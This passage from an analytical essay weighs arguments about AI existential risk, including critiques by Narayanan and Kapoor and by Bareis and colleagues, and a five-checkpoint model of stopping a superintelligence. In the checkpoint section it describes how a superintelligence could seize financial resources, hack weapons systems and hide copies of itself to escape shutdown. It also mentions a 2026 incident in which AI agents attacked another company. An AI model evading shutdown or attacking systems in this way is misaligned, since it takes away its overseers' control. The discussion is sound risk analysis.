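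The AI Futures Project doubts that this distinction works. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too, and in one exchange two skilled groups' estimates of the annual risk of dying from it differed by a factor of ten. The project also points out that in early March 2020, some people thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it required several unproven assumptions.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right to distrust exact figures. Carlsmith's estimate, for example, depended heavily on guesses about two of its premises. But not knowing whether a risk is zero doesn't justify treating it as zero. Astronomers kept measuring the asteroid YR4 until they knew whether it would hit Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this, since they want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty.

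In practice, the two sides disagree about what else to do. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because one flaw or theft could then affect everyone. Some of their proposals, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents, would help whichever side is right, and the AI Futures Project supports these. Others are riskier, such as releasing powerful models openly, which would prevent a few companies from controlling AI but, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, could make a superintelligence harder to contain.

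Resilience raises Q, the chance of recovery in Sienicki and Sienicki's formula. It helps most in disasters that leave people in charge, but would do little against an AI that already had lasting control. It therefore cannot replace efforts to prevent that outcome.

### What researchers take for granted

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) also criticise the literature on existential risk as speculative. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers for undefended assumptions. Many treated AI as a rival to humans, and a considerable share linked loss of control to consciousness or similar qualities. Some gave surprisingly definite forecasts. One argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and another suggested that a particular kind of AI could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%.

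Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI depends on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these imagined futures are "wishful worries", or problems it would be nice to have instead of the ones people face, and that policymakers should not prioritize them.

Their review is a good reason to distrust any argument in which AI grows more powerful by itself, or any forecast that presents guesswork as a precise number. But it does not show that the danger is unreal. If a paper doesn't explain where the chips will come from, its argument has a gap, but the chips may still arrive. The case for existential risk also doesn't depend on AI being conscious.

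The review also leaves out most of the debate. Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024, and they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the subject. The work they missed includes Binder's on industry and Kulveit and colleagues' on institutions, both topics they found neglected. The search also predates the incidents of 2026.

Bareis and colleagues add that attention is limited, so worrying about a distant catastrophe could distract governments from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found little evidence that this had happened. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several laws on deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk.

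### Chances to intervene

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic because they see many steps between a new ability and a disaster. Critics make a similar objection to any argument in which AI becomes dangerous in stages, saying that people could intervene at each one. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, says the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one.

Swoboda and colleagues set out a fuller version of this argument with five "checkpoints". People can decide whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, and whether to give AI access to weapons of mass destruction. If those four checkpoints fail, people can still try to switch the superintelligence off.

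Several checkpoints are safer than one only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose people have an even chance of stopping the danger at each of the five checkpoints. If the chances are independent, the danger gets past all five about 3% of the time (1/32). Suppose there is also a 20% chance that companies are competing too fiercely to stop it at any checkpoint. The danger then gets through 22.5% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/32).

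Swoboda and colleagues think the last four checkpoints would probably fail, because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They reach this conclusion too quickly, because they assume intelligence can substitute for nearly everything else. However clever an AI was, it would still need machines or people to maintain its hardware, and replacing those people would take time.

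They have more hope for the first checkpoint, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system before they build it, and then to agree not to build it. New models have often surprised their developers. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined. OpenAI did put its largest planned training run on hold in 2026, so a company can stop by itself, but it did so only after its agents had attacked another company.

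Checkpoints can fail in at least four ways:

| Cause of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | AI passes the checkpoint before people can respond | Britain took 27 months to change its fatigue-testing rule after the last Comet crash |
| Secrecy | Nobody knows that AI has reached the checkpoint | OpenAI got the alert that led to its investigation eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face |
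| Competition | Whoever stops first falls behind | No leading AI company joined the proposed pause in 2023 |
| Dependence | Stopping would cost people something they need | A worldwide computer shutdown would threaten supplies of food and medicine |

The two steps in Gil's argument differ greatly in this respect. Self-improvement could happen within months, inside a few companies that have commercial reasons to keep it secret. Outsiders might learn that AI had passed this checkpoint only when the companies chose to tell them. Robots and factories would spread more slowly and in the open, so people would have a much better chance of intervening, though they would have to do so before they came to rely on what the robots made.
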